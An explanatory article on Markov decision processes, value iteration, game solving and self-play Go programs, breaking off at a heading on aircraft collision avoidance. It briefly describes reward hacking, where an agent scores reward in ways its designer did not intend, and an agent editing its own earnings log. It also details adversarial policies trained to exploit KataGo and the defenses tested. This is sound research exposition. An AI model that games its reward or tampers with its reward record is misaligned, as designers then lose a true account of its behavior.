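# Decision problems, policies and reward signals in the planning of autonomous agents

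## The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem is a description of what an agent can do, what may follow from each action and how good each result is. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. Economists and philosophers use such descriptions to study rational choice. Engineers write them down so that a computer can calculate what a machine should do.

Framing a task as a decision problem suits machines that act without supervision. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. The designers of a self-driving car or a delivery robot cannot list every situation it will meet, but they can describe the problem in general terms and look for a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation.

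A decision problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model that came out of operations research in the 1950s. Richard Bellman published its central equation in 1957. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on games already contained one of the main solution methods, though people recognized this only later. Ronald Howard devised another method while working on the mailing of Sears catalogues. In 1965 Karl Johan Åström extended the theory to agents that observe their situation imperfectly.

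Much of today's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error. Its standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), includes an example in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* about a robot that collects empty cans and has to watch its battery. A simpler version of that example is enough to show all the parts of a decision problem.

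### A robot with two battery levels

The robot's battery is either high or low. When the battery is high, the robot works, which earns 2 and leaves the battery high or low with equal probability. When the battery is low, the robot can either recharge, which earns nothing and brings the battery back to high, or keep working and risk running flat. If it runs flat, somebody has to rescue it, which incurs a penalty of $c$, and restart it with the battery high.

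| Battery now | Action | Chance | Reward | Battery next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | work | 0.5 | 2 | high |
| high | work | 0.5 | 2 | low |
| low | recharge | 1 | 0 | high |
| low | work | 0.5 | 2 | low |
| low | work | 0.5 | −*c* | high |

The first column lists the states. A state is the information about the situation that the next step depends on, which here is just the battery level. The second column lists the actions. The chances and the last column together form the transition model, which gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. The reward is the number assigned to a single step.

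These five lines are a complete MDP. The format puts few limits on what can go into it. A time step need not be a fixed length of time, and an action can be a motor voltage or a decision to go to graduate school. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also applies the format to a vat of bacteria: the states are sensor readings, the actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, and the reward is how fast the vat produces a useful chemical. According to the chapter, choosing the states and actions well is still more art than science.

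### From single rewards to a whole run

The robot should not simply grab the largest reward at each step, since recharging earns nothing and may still be wise. What counts is the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The robot's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 2 counts as 1.8 if it is delayed by one step and as about 0.70 if it is delayed by ten.

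Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two purposes for the discount. It keeps the return finite when a run has no end, and it favors reaching a goal sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a robot that earned 2 at every step forever would have a return of 20. Murphy also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run stops at the next step. Under this interpretation, the battery robot has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step and would last about ten steps on average. For runs with a fixed, known end, such as a game with a set number of moves, the designer can omit discounting by setting $\gamma$ to 1.

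### Utility, reward, payoff and cost

Several fields study the same problem but use different terms for its quantities. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) sorted these terms by field and by whether they apply to a whole run or a single step.

| Field | Whole run | Single step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Motion planning and control theory | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
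| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | no word |
| Utility theory | utility | no word |
| Optimization | objective | no word |

The matches are approximate. Fitness, for example, is usually a policy's average score over a sample of runs, whereas a return is calculated for a single run.

Utility, the most general of these terms, is a number given to each outcome so that an agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Such numbers exist if the agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms of consistency. If the outcome is a whole run, the return is one kind of utility, which a designer has built as a sum over separate steps. In game theory, a payoff is what one player receives given all players' choices. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so a rescue cost of 10 is a reward of −10. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026), a tutorial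 for operations researchers, sets out the whole theory in costs, with a minimum wherever the reward version has a maximum.

The absolute size of the rewards often doesn't matter. Adding 1 to every reward in the battery table would raise the value of both states by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ without changing which action is better. This holds because the robot's run never ends. If the agent can end the run, adding a constant can change which behavior is best. For example, a common reward for escaping from a maze is −1 per step, which favors escaping quickly. Adding 2 to each step's reward would instead give the agent 1 for every step it stays inside.

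### Policies and their values

A policy is a rule that specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in each state or after each history. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, written $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return from $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of every other policy in every state.

The battery robot decides something only when the battery is low, so it has two policies that use no randomness: always work, or recharge when low. Set the rescue cost at 10. A working step on a low battery then earns 2 or loses 10 with equal chance, which averages −4. The values under "always work" have to satisfy

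$$v(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[0.5\,v(\text{high}) + 0.5\,v(\text{low})]$$
$$v(\text{low}) = -4 + 0.9\,[0.5\,v(\text{high}) + 0.5\,v(\text{low})]$$

and the solution is −7 on high and −13 on low. This robot would do better never to start. Under "recharge when low" the second equation becomes $v(\text{low}) = 0.9\,v(\text{high})$, and the values are 13.79 and 12.41. A robot that tosses a coin on a low battery lands in between, with 5.31 and 2.04.

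### The Bellman optimality equation

Comparing policies one at a time works for a robot with a single choice. It soon becomes hopeless, because the number of deterministic policies multiplies with every state: fifty states with two actions each already allow about a million billion of them. Bellman's equation makes it possible to find the best values without going through the policies. It reads

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\big]$$

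where $v_*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under an optimal policy and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. In words: the value of a state is what the best action there yields on average, counting the reward for the step itself plus the discounted value of the state that follows.

There is one such equation for each state. The robot has two:

$$v_*(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.45\,v_*(\text{high}) + 0.45\,v_*(\text{low})$$
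$$v_*(\text{low}) = \max\{\,0.9\,v_*(\text{high}),\;\; 1 - c/2 + 0.45\,v_*(\text{high}) + 0.45\,v_*(\text{low})\,\}$$

The first entry in the braces is the value of recharging and the second is the value of working. If recharging has the larger value when $c = 10$, then $v_*(\text{low}) = 0.9\,v_*(\text{high})$. The first equation then gives $v_*(\text{high}) = 2/0.145 = 13.79$, so $v_*(\text{low}) = 12.41$. Working once on a low battery and behaving optimally from then on is worth $1 - 5 + 0.45 \times (13.79 + 12.41) = 7.79$. This is less than 12.41, which confirms that recharging is optimal.

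The check used only one step of lookahead. Once the values are known, that is enough to pick the right action in every state, because the value of the next state already accounts for all later rewards.

Working and recharging on low battery are equally good when the rescue penalty $c$ is about 0.76. Below that, the robot should keep working until its battery runs out. At $c = 0.5$, the optimal values are 14.375 on high and 13.125 on low, while recharging on low has a value of only 12.94. The threshold also depends on the discount factor and equals $2(2-\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$, which is 2 when $\gamma = 0$ and falls toward two thirds as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At a rescue penalty of 1, two otherwise identical robots can therefore have different optimal policies if one has a higher discount factor.

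### Value iteration

Solving by supposition and check is fine for two states. For larger problems the basic method is value iteration, which turns the Bellman equation into an instruction. Start with any guess for the values, put the guess into the right-hand side, and take what comes out as the next guess. One pass over all the states is a sweep. Starting from zero, with a rescue cost of 10, the robot's values develop like this:

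| Sweep | High | Low, if it recharges | Low, if it works | Low, the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 1.80 | −3.10 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 4.12 | 2.61 | −1.89 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 9.14 | 7.77 | 3.14 | 7.77 |
| 20 | 12.17 | 10.79 | 6.17 | 10.79 |
| 50 | 13.72 | 12.35 | 7.72 | 12.35 |
| 71 | 13.79 | 12.41 | 7.79 | 12.41 |

The numbers after $k$ sweeps are the best the robot could expect if the run stopped after $k$ steps. They climb because each sweep includes one more future step.

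Convergence is not luck. Murphy gives the reason: each sweep shrinks the largest error across all the states at least by the factor $\gamma$. At 0.9 that means losing a tenth of the remaining error per sweep, which is slow, and at 0.99 it would be ten times slower. But the policy often settles long before the values do. In the table recharging beats working from the first sweep on, so a designer who wanted only the policy could have stopped seventy sweeps early. (Nothing in the first sweep would have told the designer so. That takes a bound on the error that remains.)

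### What the state has to contain

All of this rests on the Markov property, the assumption that the current state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. In symbols,

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the Markov property as a requirement on the state rather than a claim about the world. The state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Suppose the robot's battery wears out a little with every rescue. "High" and "low" then no longer determine the probabilities of the next state, because a low battery that has been through twenty rescues is more likely to run out than a new one at the same level. Adding the number of rescues to the state solves this. One can always restore the Markov property in this way, if necessary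 by making the entire history the state, but the state set then soon becomes unmanageable. According to Büyüktahtakın, a summary can replace the history without loss if the available actions, the costs and the probabilities of the next state depend on the history only through that summary.

A different difficulty arises when the right state exists but the agent cannot see it. If the robot reads its battery gauge correctly only four times in five, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees only imperfect evidence of the state. The robot can keep a belief state, which is its probability distribution over the possible states given what it has observed. With two battery levels, the belief state is one number, the probability that the battery is high.

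The robot starts with a battery that is certain to be high and works for one step, after which high and low are equally likely. The gauge then reads high, which happens with probability 0.8 if the battery is high and 0.2 if it is low, so by Bayes' rule the belief that the battery is high rises to 0.80. The robot works again and does not need a rescue. Out of 100 robots in this position, 80 had a high battery before the second step, and 40 of those stay high while 40 drop to low. The other 20 had a low battery, and 10 of them run flat and need a rescue. Our robot is one of the 90 that did not run flat, and 40 of those have a high battery, so the belief falls to 40/90, or 0.44. A second high reading raises it to 0.76.

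To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a mechanic will repair the gauge before the next step, so the values found earlier apply from then on. Suppose also that recharging a battery that is already high only wastes a step. Recharging is then worth 12.41 whether the battery is high or low. Working is worth 13.79 if the battery is high and 7.79 if it is low, so it is the better choice only when the robot's belief that the battery is high exceeds 0.77. The robot should therefore work after the first reading and recharge after the second, even though the gauge shows the same thing both times.

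A rule can produce this behavior if it maps beliefs to actions, but not if it maps gauge readings to actions. Because the belief state has the Markov property, which the reading lacks, a POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs. Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable" in general and describes the usual alternatives, such as treating the last few observations as the state or training a neural network with a memory. Some working systems still use belief states, including those for aircraft collision avoidance.

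### The existence theorem and its conditions

An optimal policy is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The agent therefore doesn't need one policy for starting with a high battery and another for starting with a low one, and it can't do better by remembering past states or choosing actions at random.

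RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* prove that one deterministic, memoryless policy does at least as well from every state as any other policy, including policies that use the full history and randomize. The proof first shows that memory is unnecessary. From a fixed starting state, a policy's value depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. For any policy with memory, there is a memoryless one with the same discounted totals, which picks the actions in each state in the same proportions as the original. Next, the proof takes the best value that memoryless policies can reach in each state and considers the policy that always picks the best action by one step of lookahead on those values. Repeating the lookahead under this policy never lowers the values and converges to the policy's own value, so this policy reaches the best value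 in every state. The policy doesn't need to randomize, because with finitely many actions, at least one is always as good as any other.

The theorem applies only when the run has no fixed end. He and Cevher (2024), in *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming*, point out that with a fixed end the optimal policy must also depend on the time. At a rescue cost of 1, the battery robot should normally recharge when its battery is low. If it knows that this is its last step, it should work instead, because working brings an average reward of 0.5 and a full battery is no longer useful.

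The theorem is very strong within its scope, but it applies only after somebody has supplied the decision problem. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* lists three assumptions behind an exact solution that are "rarely true in practice": accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computation, and states with the Markov property. The setup also assumes that the reward is the right one and that the agent is separate from its environment. These two assumptions are so basic that they are easy to overlook.

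The robot's designer chose two battery levels, high and low, as its states. The theorem therefore guarantees the best policy only among those that choose actions based on these levels. If wear also matters and the states leave it out, the guarantee applies to the model but not to the real robot.

An error in the model can change which action is optimal. With a penalty of 10 for a rescue, recharging is optimal as long as a robot working on a low battery keeps going with a probability below about 0.93. The probability in the table is 0.5, well below that threshold. The can-collecting robot has a smaller margin. In *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning*, an interactive version from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project, raising one transition probability to 0.9 makes searching for cans the best action at both battery levels.

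No calculation inside the problem can reveal a mistaken reward. The robot with $c = 10$ and the robot with $c = 0.5$ have opposite policies, and each policy is optimal for its own reward. Often the designer cannot measure the desired outcome directly and has to reward a measurable proxy. The agent may then engage in reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might learn to capture them even when this loses the game. It recommends rewarding only the win, since the reward should convey what the designer wants and not how to get it.

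These methods can become impractical even though their computation grows only polynomially with the number of states, because the number of states multiplies with each variable added. If the battery robot also has a position on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the problem has 20,000 states. Adding ten doors that may each be open or shut raises that to over 20 million. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions. Although its rules are known exactly and its positions have the Markov property, solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years by the chapter's estimate.

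The last assumption concerns the boundary between the agent and its environment. In the chapter, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. The calculation of its reward also belongs there, even when it takes place inside the machine. The battery table has no action for editing the earnings log. If the real robot had one, the optimal policy for the table would not be optimal for the robot. The table also has fixed probabilities. If a rescue crew read the robot's program in advance and came more slowly to robots programmed to take risks, the consequences of an action would depend on the robot's policy, which the transition model cannot represent.

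### Planning and learning

All the calculations so far used the table. Working out a policy from a known model like this is called planning. Murphy notes that the word can also mean computing a fixed sequence of actions, whereas a policy specifies an action for every state the agent might reach. In reinforcement learning, the agent has no table. It acts, observes the reward and the next state, and uses these observations to improve its policy.

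The best-known method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what each action is worth in each state. After every step the method moves the estimate a little toward what the step suggests:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The part in brackets is the Bellman equation with one observed step in place of the average over all possible steps. $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves.

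A robot that learns by trial, unlike one that plans, can miss the optimal policy because of one unlucky outcome. Suppose a rescue gives a reward of −0.5, where working on a low battery is the optimal policy, and the robot begins with all estimates at zero and $\eta = 0.1$. It works on a high battery, earns 2, and the estimate for that action rises to 0.2. The battery is now low, and the robot tries working and runs flat. The estimate for working on low becomes $0.1 \times (-0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or −0.032, while the estimate for recharging is still zero. If the robot always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will recharge on every low battery from then on and never correct its estimate for working.

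A learning agent has to keep trying actions that look worse. A simple scheme is to choose an action at random in, say, one step out of ten. This solves the problem at $c = 0.5$, but at $c = 10$ the robot continues to need occasional rescues even after it has learned how large the penalty is. Murphy's overview describes more refined schemes, which steer the trials toward actions whose results are still uncertain. A designer can also combine learning and planning by having the agent estimate the transition model from experience and then plan with the estimate, which usually takes fewer trials.

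A learning agent gets its data from the states it visits, which is a major advantage in large problems. Value iteration spends as much effort on a state that never occurs as on one that occurs daily. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* cites TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played with exceptional skill but may have chosen bad moves in a large fraction of all positions, as long as those positions never came up against expert opponents.

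## Go, an exact problem whose optimal policy is unknown

The rules of Go define the game completely, so a description of it cannot be wrong in the way the battery robot's table could be wrong about a real robot. Black and White take turns either placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid or passing. Stones of one color that connect along the lines form a group, and a group with no empty intersection next to it is removed from the board. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who holds more of the board wins.

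In Go, the actions are the legal moves, and each move leads to exactly one next position. The reward is 0 until the end of the game, when the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Most rule sets include a superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, so that a game cannot repeat forever. Whether a move is legal then depends on earlier positions, so the state has to include them as well as the stones on the board. Even a 2×2 board, which has only 57 legal positions, allows more than 386 billion different games.

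Each of the 361 intersections on the full board can be empty, black or white, which gives $3^{361}$, or about $1.74 \times 10^{172}$, arrangements. About 1.2% of them are legal. According to MathWorld, John Tromp determined the exact number of legal arrangements, roughly $2.08 \times 10^{170}$, on January 20, 2016. The universe has something like $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody can write down a table of values for Go, let alone run value iteration on it.

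### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They built a database of the results of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, starting with one piece and working up. They then used other programs to search forward from the opening until they reached positions in this database. The proof needed about $10^{14}$ positions, or one in five million of the total.

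The proof could skip so many positions because a player needs only one good reply. In checkers, White has seven replies to the opening move written 09-13. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that one leads to a draw and that the other six give Black at least a draw. White can't do better with any of those six, so the proof didn't need to establish whether they lose. Alpha-beta search applies this reasoning throughout the tree of possible moves. With $b$ moves per position and a depth of $d$ moves, it examines about $b^{d/2}$ positions in the best case instead of $b^d$.

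This proof is a weak solution, which gives a strategy from the starting position. If the opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise, and only a strong solution yields an optimal policy for all of them. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result without giving a strategy. For example, the first player can win the board game Hex, but nobody knows how on large boards.

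Othello is much larger than checkers, with about $10^{28}$ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, announced a weak solution, again a draw. He selected 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the draw. He then checked the predictions with a modified version of the Othello program Edax, which solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searched $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ positions to do so. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, looked at the changed code and approved it in a forum thread (Delorme (2023), in *Othello is solved (weakly)*). Nobody had peer-reviewed or replicated the proof when the Information Processing Society of Japan explained it to its members in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024).

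Takizawa's program never loses if the proof is right, but it may only draw against an opponent who blunders. He proposed an intermediate goal, semi-strong solving, for software that always makes the best move. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) defines this as a correct result for every position that can arise while at least one player plays optimally, and achieves it for Othello on a 6×6 board.

These methods offer little hope for Go. Even a saving that reduced the number of positions to its square root would leave about $10^{85}$.

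### Optimal play against an opponent

The Bellman equation averages over what may happen next, which makes sense when chance decides. In Go an opponent decides, and the opponent wants the opposite result. Go is a zero-sum game: whatever payoff one player gains, the other loses. The value of a position then follows from the minimax rule,

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a v(s_a) & \text{if it is our turn} \\ \min_a v(s_a) & \text{if it is the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

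where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. This value is the best result a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. An optimal policy secures it against everyone.

Such a policy may not be the best against a particular opponent. If the opponent always follows the same policy, its replies become part of the transition model, and the game becomes an ordinary MDP. The best response is the optimal policy of this MDP, and it may set a trap that a perfect opponent would punish.

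In rock-paper-scissors both players choose at once, and the best policy is random. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a player who always chooses rock can lose every round. Choosing each option with probability 1/3 guarantees an average of 0, and no policy guarantees more. A player who chooses rock with probability 1/2 and the other two with probability 1/4 each loses 0.25 per round on average to an opponent who always plays paper. This 0.25 is the policy's exploitability, the amount by which a best response to it scores above the minimax value, which is 0 here. Go players see the whole board and move in turn, so an optimal Go policy doesn't need to randomize.

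Even this meaning of "optimal" depends on the zero-sum condition. Suppose two robots reach a narrow door from opposite sides. Each must go or wait, without knowing what the other will choose. Passing first is worth 3, passing second is worth 1, and they get nothing if both go and block each other or if both wait. In each cell, robot A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
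| A waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The most A can guarantee is an average of 0.75, by going with probability 1/4. If B follows the same cautious policy, A can do better by always going, which would earn 2.25 on average. This could not happen in a zero-sum game, where two players who each secure their best guarantee are also playing best responses to each other.

Two arrangements are stable, one where A always goes first and one where B does. Both robots earn more than 0.75 under either one, but each prefers to go first, and if both try to, they block the door. A has an optimal policy only once something outside the table, such as a traffic rule, settles what B will do.

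### Search guided by learned values

Go has an optimal policy, and strong programs try to approximate it. The best-known design is AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi within 24 hours. It beat the strongest programs of the time, including Stockfish in chess. Although the same design works for different games, a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

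The network takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses them to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. On each visit it walks down from the current position, choosing at every step the move with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

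until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. $Q$ is the average estimate found below that move so far, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the position and $N(s,a)$ those to the move. The constant $k$ sets the weight of the second term. The search evaluates the new position with the network and updates the averages on the way back up.

With $k = 1$ and a position with 100 visits, a move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits scores 0.57. A move with an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.1 and 4 visits scores 0.65, so the next visit goes to the less explored move. After a few hundred or thousand visits, the program typically plays the move with the most visits.

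Training adjusts the network's move probabilities toward the choices of the search and its estimates toward the actual results of the games. The improved network then guides better searches. In idealized versions of self-play, this kind of improvement provably leads to a policy that no opponent can exploit, but real training offers no such guarantee. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one and loses to another, a learner can keep improving against its latest version without getting any closer to the optimum.

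### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, an AlphaZero-style program that was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, so the game became an MDP with KataGo as part of the environment. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training and play it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It started from a random network and practiced on early, weak versions of KataGo before facing stronger ones.

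The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

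A second adversary, trained against the patched program with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It induced KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is well above the level of the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture.

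The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

These results give a lower bound on KataGo's distance from optimal play. If the players draw colors by lot, Go is symmetric and its minimax value is 0. An opponent that wins 97.3% of the time earns about 0.95 per game, so KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. A beginner who loses every game to a professional has an exploitability of 1, which is hardly worse, so exploitability is a poor measure of ordinary playing strength. It counts a weakness in full even if nobody could ever find it. Wang and colleagues therefore also reported how much computation the attack needed.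 People already knew that KataGo was not perfect, but they were surprised that its mistakes took little computation to find and were easy for a human to avoid.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against a defended version at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each. The first was to train KataGo on more ring positions, as its later versions had been. The second was to run nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its reading of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points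 directly.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
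| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the superko rule. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake.

The defenses increased the computation needed for an attack, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once the program searched more. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But each defended program still lost to some new adversary, usually through another version of the ring, although human players find the versions equally easy to handle. The transformer also lost, so the convolutional network cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses.

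Searching for such weaknesses now takes fewer resources in some settings. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that collects many different situations in which an agent fails, without training an adversary. MADRID can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain, which for a Go program would amount to solving the game.

### Standards other than optimality

Since nobody can compute the optimal policy, a designer could instead use satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s. A satisficing program sets a level that counts as good enough and takes the first option that reaches it. In Go, it might play the first move with an estimated winning chance above 60%, which would save it from comparing all the moves. One objection is that choosing the level well means weighing the effort of further search against the likely gain, which is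 again an optimization problem. Simon's answer was that the level can adjust by a rule of thumb, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are not. Adjusting the level would not have helped KataGo, however, because its estimate was above 99% in games it was about to lose, so its moves would have met almost any level.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian kept the idea of an optimum but applied it to programs instead of actions. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine:

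$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E)$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $\ell$ on that machine in the environments $E$. $V$ already accounts for thinking time, because a slow program acts late or examines fewer moves. For example, Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than the convolutional network on the same computing budget.

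Russell and Subramanian prove bounded optimality for a restricted class of agents. For harder cases they offer a looser standard, under which a program only has to match the best one when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. Whether a program meets either standard depends on $E$. If KataGo's environments contain only ordinary opponents, its weakness against rings has almost no effect on its results, and removing that weakness could waste computation. If they include trained adversaries, the same program is a poor choice.

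*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) departs further from optimality. It criticizes the field for modeling environments carefully while having no standard model of an agent, for assuming that a reward can express every goal, and for treating learning as a search for a solution after which the agent can stop. It uses board games as an example of this last mistake and favors studying agents that keep adapting.

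The KataGo attacks give this proposal some support, since they relied on a frozen opponent that repeated the same mistake. Tseng and colleagues also suggest defenses that update the program while an adversary is learning to exploit it. But Abel and colleagues leave open how to measure success without an optimum, and an agent that keeps changing may also get steadily worse.

Defenders of optimality can reply that an optimum is useful even if no agent reaches it. Abel and colleagues themselves quote Sutton and Barto's point that an agent can try to maximize its reward without achieving the maximum. Expected return ranks policies whether or not anyone knows the best one. A known optimum also provides an absolute test. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, compared their proof of checkers with the main lines of human analysis and found unimportant errors in the human analysis.

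The reply works well for a fixed environment but less well for Go. Ranking Go programs by their guaranteed result would tie nearly all of them for last place, because a perfect opponent would presumably beat them all. Ranking them by their results against each other doesn't always produce an order, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A designer has to decide which opponents to count to get a meaningful ranking.

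### When the world does not wait

Go is unusually convenient in one respect, because the board doesn't change while a player thinks. Standard MDPs assume the same of every environment. Ramstedt and Pal (2019) point out in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often work around this assumption by pausing a simulator while the agent chooses, or by ensuring that it chooses almost instantly. Neither is always possible for a robot in a busy street.

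In their alternative, the agent has exactly one time step to choose its next action, while the previous choice takes effect. The current situation is no longer enough to predict what follows, so the state becomes a pair $(s_t, a_t)$ that includes the action already under way. The agent chooses $a_{t+1}$ before it sees $s_{t+1}$. With this larger state, the problem is an ordinary MDP again.

The battery robot shows what the delay can cost. Keep the rescue cost at 10, and suppose again that recharging a high battery only wastes a step. While the robot works on a high battery, it must now commit to its next action without knowing whether the battery will be high or low. Its best policy is to recharge after every working step, even though half of those recharges are unnecessary. Starting with a high battery and a working step, its value is

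$$v = 2 + 0.9 \times 0.9\,v,$$

which gives 10.53. The robot that could wait and look had a value of 13.79.

A learning agent also has to discover from experience that its choices take effect one step late. Ramstedt and Pal found that a widely used algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, performed worse on simulated control tasks when the simulator no longer paused while the agent chose an action. They then built a version that used the known delay directly, and it outperformed the original in real time.

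Their solution requires the agent to choose an action within one step, or to split a longer computation into stages that each fit within a step. Language-model agents often reason for much longer, and for varying lengths of time. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), developers usually train them in environments that don't change until the model acts. This suits coding, where the files normally don't change while the model reasons. In a real-time environment, the agent also has to decide how long to reason, because the situation in which its action takes effect depends on when it stops reasoning.

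## Aircraft collision avoidance, a decision problem solved in advance

Pilots on a collision course have seconds to act, so a system that advises them must compute quickly. Large airliners worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a backup in case air traffic control and the pilots' lookout fail. TCAS extrapolates the paths of nearby aircraft in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules to decide when to tell the pilots to climb or descend. Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers instead. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP and solved it on the ground, so the onboard computer only has to look up the results and combine them.

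### Fifteen million states

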